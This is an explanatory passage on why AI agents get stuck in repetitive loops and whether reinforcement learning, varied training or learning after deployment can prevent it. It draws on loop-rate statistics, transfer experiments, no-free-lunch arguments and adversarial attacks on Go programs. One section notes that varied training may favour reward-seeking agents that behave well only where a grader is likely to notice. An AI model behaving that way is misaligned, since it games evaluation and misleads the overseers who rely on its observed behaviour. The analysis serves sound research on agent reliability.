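The probability that a walk is endless is 4% after three returns, 58% after six and 99.4% after ten. This raises the probability of another jump from 30% at the start to 70% after six returns and 99.6% after ten. Endless walks are too rare to noticeably change the probability of a jump at the start, but they account for nearly all the training data that contain ten returns. A developer who wants a model to leave loops may therefore need to remove even rare looping transcripts from its training data, or add examples in which the model identifies the repetition and does something else.

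### How reinforcement learning discourages loops

Reinforcement learning can act on the whole answer. Liquid AI's January 2026 post *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports how often a small reasoning model fell into loops at four stages of training. The rate was 15.74% after mid-training, 14.98% after supervised fine-tuning, 4.32% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.36% after reinforcement learning.

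This works because, in the Jais training, a mathematics or programming answer scores zero if it reaches the length limit, as a looping answer does. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the average. If one attempt loops and the other 15 are correct, the looping attempt scores 0.94 below the average, so training makes it less probable. If all 16 loop, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on loops that the model already sometimes avoids.

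The reinforcement learning in *Jais 3* used Arabic prompts, while the loop test used mostly English datasets. The average loop rate still fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, which suggests that the benefit carried over between languages. But the models also lost some abilities during training. For each of the five larger models, 4% to 6% of the mathematics problems it could solve at first had no correct attempt the last time they came up. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because a model that rarely solves a problem can easily fail 16 times in a row.

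### Recovery in environments the agent did not train on

An agent can learn to recover from errors in one setting without being able to do so in another. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this with five simulated environments. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA a set of questions to answer with a search engine, TextCraft a crafting game, ALFWorld a household, and BabyAI a grid with objects to find and move. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested them in all five. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores changed by these amounts, out of 100:

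| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training raised scores by an average of about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. The gains transferred much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

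Skills carried over best between similar environments. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because both involve searching and picking out relevant details. Training on BabyAI instead lowered the score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on the list.

In one of their examples, an agent trained in ALFWorld was given a SearchQA question and kept sending nearly identical searches, which returned the same results each time. The agent trained on SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its searches more specific and recovered. ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so it gives an agent little chance to learn how to use an informative reply. A single example can't show how common such loops are, and the scores in the table don't measure them.

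Reinforcement learning can also make an agent's attempts less varied. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained agents on puzzles such as Sokoban and Sudoku, which require kinds of planning unfamiliar to the agents from pretraining. Standard reinforcement learning slightly improved the agents' most probable attempt but reduced the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed.

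Training can raise an agent's success rate on the first attempt while lowering its success rate over several attempts. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving any puzzle on each attempt, which gives it an 89% chance of solving a given puzzle within ten attempts. If training makes it solve the same quarter of the puzzles every time and never the rest, its first-attempt success rate rises to 25%, but its success rate within ten attempts falls from 89% to 25%. The trained agent is also more likely to repeat its mistake when it gets stuck.

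*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports better generalisation from training models on many ordinary tasks inside a computer they can explore, whereas other methods use only software engineering tasks. Xi and colleagues may therefore have found small gains partly because they trained models in one narrow environment at a time. They also used small models that were old by late 2026.

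### What varied training favours

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research describe mathematically how training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, so variety might help.

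A simplified calculation, which is not part of the framework, shows how this could happen. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment becomes 10% more common with each update there. A general strategy becomes 5% more common with each update in any environment, but starts out 1,000 times rarer than the trick. After 200 updates in one environment, the trick is still far more common. If the developer spreads the same 200 updates over ten environments, each with its own trick, every trick gets 20 updates and becomes 6.7 times as common. The general strategy becomes about 17,000 times as common and ends up more common than any of the tricks.

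One general strategy of this kind would be to check whether the last action changed anything and try something else if it didn't. But varied training also selects for strategies that developers don't want. The framework's prediction also applies to working out what the grader rewards, since that is useful in every environment too. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simplified mathematical model, likewise concludes that reward-seeking can become dominant even from a very low starting probability if the training is varied enough. A reward-seeking agent might recover well where it expects a grader to notice and behave differently elsewhere.

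### The argument from coverage

Even very varied training leaves something out. The argument that some failures must therefore remain has three premises:

1. Training controls a model's behaviour only in situations similar to its examples.
2. Agents will always meet some situations that resemble none of the examples.
3. In some of those situations, the agent will do the wrong thing.

The first premise depends on what the model has learned. If it has memorised what to do after each error message, it won't know how to respond to a new one. If it has learned to compare the last two results and change its approach when they match, it can apply that rule even to tools that don't exist yet. Xi and colleagues' results look more like memorisation, but Liang and colleagues' models learned operations that they could combine into chains three times as long as those in training. The premise therefore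 describes some training fairly well, but it doesn't always hold.

The second premise can be made precise. If situation $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected share of future situations that $n$ training examples have missed is

$$U_n = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

Suppose 1% of an agent's work consists of a million rare situations, all equally likely. After 100 million training examples, about 0.37% of its work still involves situations missing from its training data. After a billion, the share is less than one in two million. More data can make unseen situations extremely rare if the world stays the same. But software changes and companies write new rules, and there is good evidence that agents in use for years face tasks involving things that didn't exist during training. If one task in 1,000 is of this kind, no amount of older data will reduce that share.

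### What can be proved about unseen situations

The third premise needs an argument of its own, because an agent might happen to do the right thing in every new situation. Learning theory offers one in what researchers call no-free-lunch theorems. A simple case has an agent facing a new control panel with two unlabelled buttons. In world A, the left button saves a file, and in world B, the right one does. The training data are the same in both worlds. If the agent presses the left button with probability $p$, its chances of error are

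$$e_A = 1-p, \qquad e_B = p, \qquad e_A + e_B = 1$$

The agent is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds. With $k$ buttons and $k$ such worlds, its chance of success, averaged over the worlds, is exactly $1/k$. If situations like this make up a share $q$ of the agent's work, its overall failure rate is at least $q/2$ in one of the two worlds. A larger model or more of the same data can't change this, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes the worlds.

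The theorem assumes that the training data leaves both worlds possible, the panel offers no clue, the agent has only one try, and asking for help counts as failure. Agents rarely face all four conditions at once. A tool usually comes with a description, and an agent can often try one button, see what happens and then try the other. Trying both doesn't work if the wrong button deletes the file, so the theorem matters most for actions that can't be undone.

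It also doesn't imply that loops are unavoidable. An agent that stops after three identical calls with identical results avoids that loop in both worlds, although it may never save the file. Training or the harness could in principle enforce this rule on every input, but neither can guarantee that the agent will succeed.

Even a good rule for when an agent should stop waiting for a program to finish will be wrong in some cases. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Whatever rule the agent follows, it will therefore give up on some programs that would have finished, or wait forever for some that won't.

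The proof that retraining on successful play leads to the best policy doesn't remove these limits, because it assumes the rules stay fixed. The limits on next-token objectives are a separate problem.

### Go programs trained against attacks

Go is a good test of whether training can cover every case, because the rules are fixed and the best programs are far stronger than people. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to defend programs based on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, against a known attack called the cyclic attack. The attacker gets the program to form a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, because the program doesn't recognise that the ring is in danger. The original attack beat an undefended version of KataGo in 97% of games, even though the attacking program could lose to amateurs.

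KataGo's developers had already added hand-made examples of the attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that attacker. In a third defence, they trained a new program on a different network design. After each defence, they trained new attackers:

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
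|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
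| Different network design | Cyclic, with small groups inside the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Training worked well against attacks that didn't change. In every round, the program quickly learned to win over 95% of its games against the latest attacker, and it usually still beat the earlier ones. But the new attacks were often slight variations on the old ones, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle. Even after seeing many examples, the program hadn't learned a rule that covered them all.

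These results support the first premise of the coverage argument in a setting that should have favoured the defenders, but they don't prove that a complete defence is impossible. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so finding attacks with less computation would help the defence.

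The win rates also don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Each attacker played the program many times to find positions it handled badly, whereas most people who use an agent aren't trying to trap it. A program can lose 81% of its games against one attacker and still beat almost every other opponent. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against treating training as a guarantee, but they provide little evidence about how rare doom loops could become. They also used specialised networks from 2024 or earlier, which, unlike a language model, can't read a description of the attack.

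### Transfer, stopping and human error

One reply to the coverage argument is that general skills carry over to new situations. The evidence is mixed. Xi and colleagues' agents made small gains, while the best models made very large ones on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. With better transfer, an agent fails in fewer new situations, which can greatly lower its average failure rate. But this doesn't guarantee that it won't fail. The Go programs had exceptional general skill and still failed in ways that a beginner could learn to avoid.

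An agent could also learn to stop when a situation is unfamiliar. It wouldn't need to know the right action, so the two-button result wouldn't apply. But it would have to recognise unfamiliar situations reliably, and the tests of unfamiliarity described earlier often failed.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose 1% of tasks are unfamiliar, and the agent fails half of those. A detector that stops the agent on 90% of unfamiliar tasks would reduce these failures from 0.5% of all tasks to 0.05%. If it also stopped the agent on 5% of familiar tasks, it would cause about 12 unnecessary stops for every failure it prevented. A lack of progress is often easier to detect than unfamiliarity. An agent that has received the same error five times has good reason to stop, even if the error is familiar.

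Defenders of language-model agents can also point out that people fail in unfamiliar situations, repeat useless actions and misjudge when to give up. Employers don't demand a guarantee that a new employee will never get stuck. For most work, the fair comparison is between how often an agent and a person fail, and how much damage their failures do.

The agent can still compare badly with a person if it fails where a person wouldn't. One of Tseng and colleagues' standards was whether a program could avoid losing through blunders that a human would not make, and none of their defended programs met it. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. If one employee misreads an unusual form, a colleague may read it correctly, but 1,000 copies of the same agent may all misread it.

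### Learning after deployment

An agent that kept learning while in use could train on each new failure. The Go results suggest this would help, because defending a program against a known attack took few resources. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update the program while its opponents are still learning to beat it.

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day, and one problem makes them fail once in a million tasks. That would cause about 36 failures a year. If the company could detect the problem and correct the model after the first failure, there would be only one. But if 50 new problems appeared each year, there would still be at least 50 failures. Learning after deployment can therefore keep the average failure rate low in a changing world, which may not be possible with a fixed model. It can't guarantee that the agents never fail, because each problem has to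 occur once before the model is corrected. A single failure may be acceptable if it wastes a search, but not if it deletes a company's only backup.

The updates must also leave the agent's existing skills intact. Xi and colleagues found that an agent trained in one environment after another forgot little. After training on WebShop, the agent scored 86.5 there, and after further training on TextCraft it still scored 86.3. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a mixture of them, although the agent forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA than of the others.

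Skills the agent had never practised directly were more easily lost. An agent trained only on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. A company that updated its agent after every failure would therefore have to test it on other kinds of work each time, including work that had never caused a problem.
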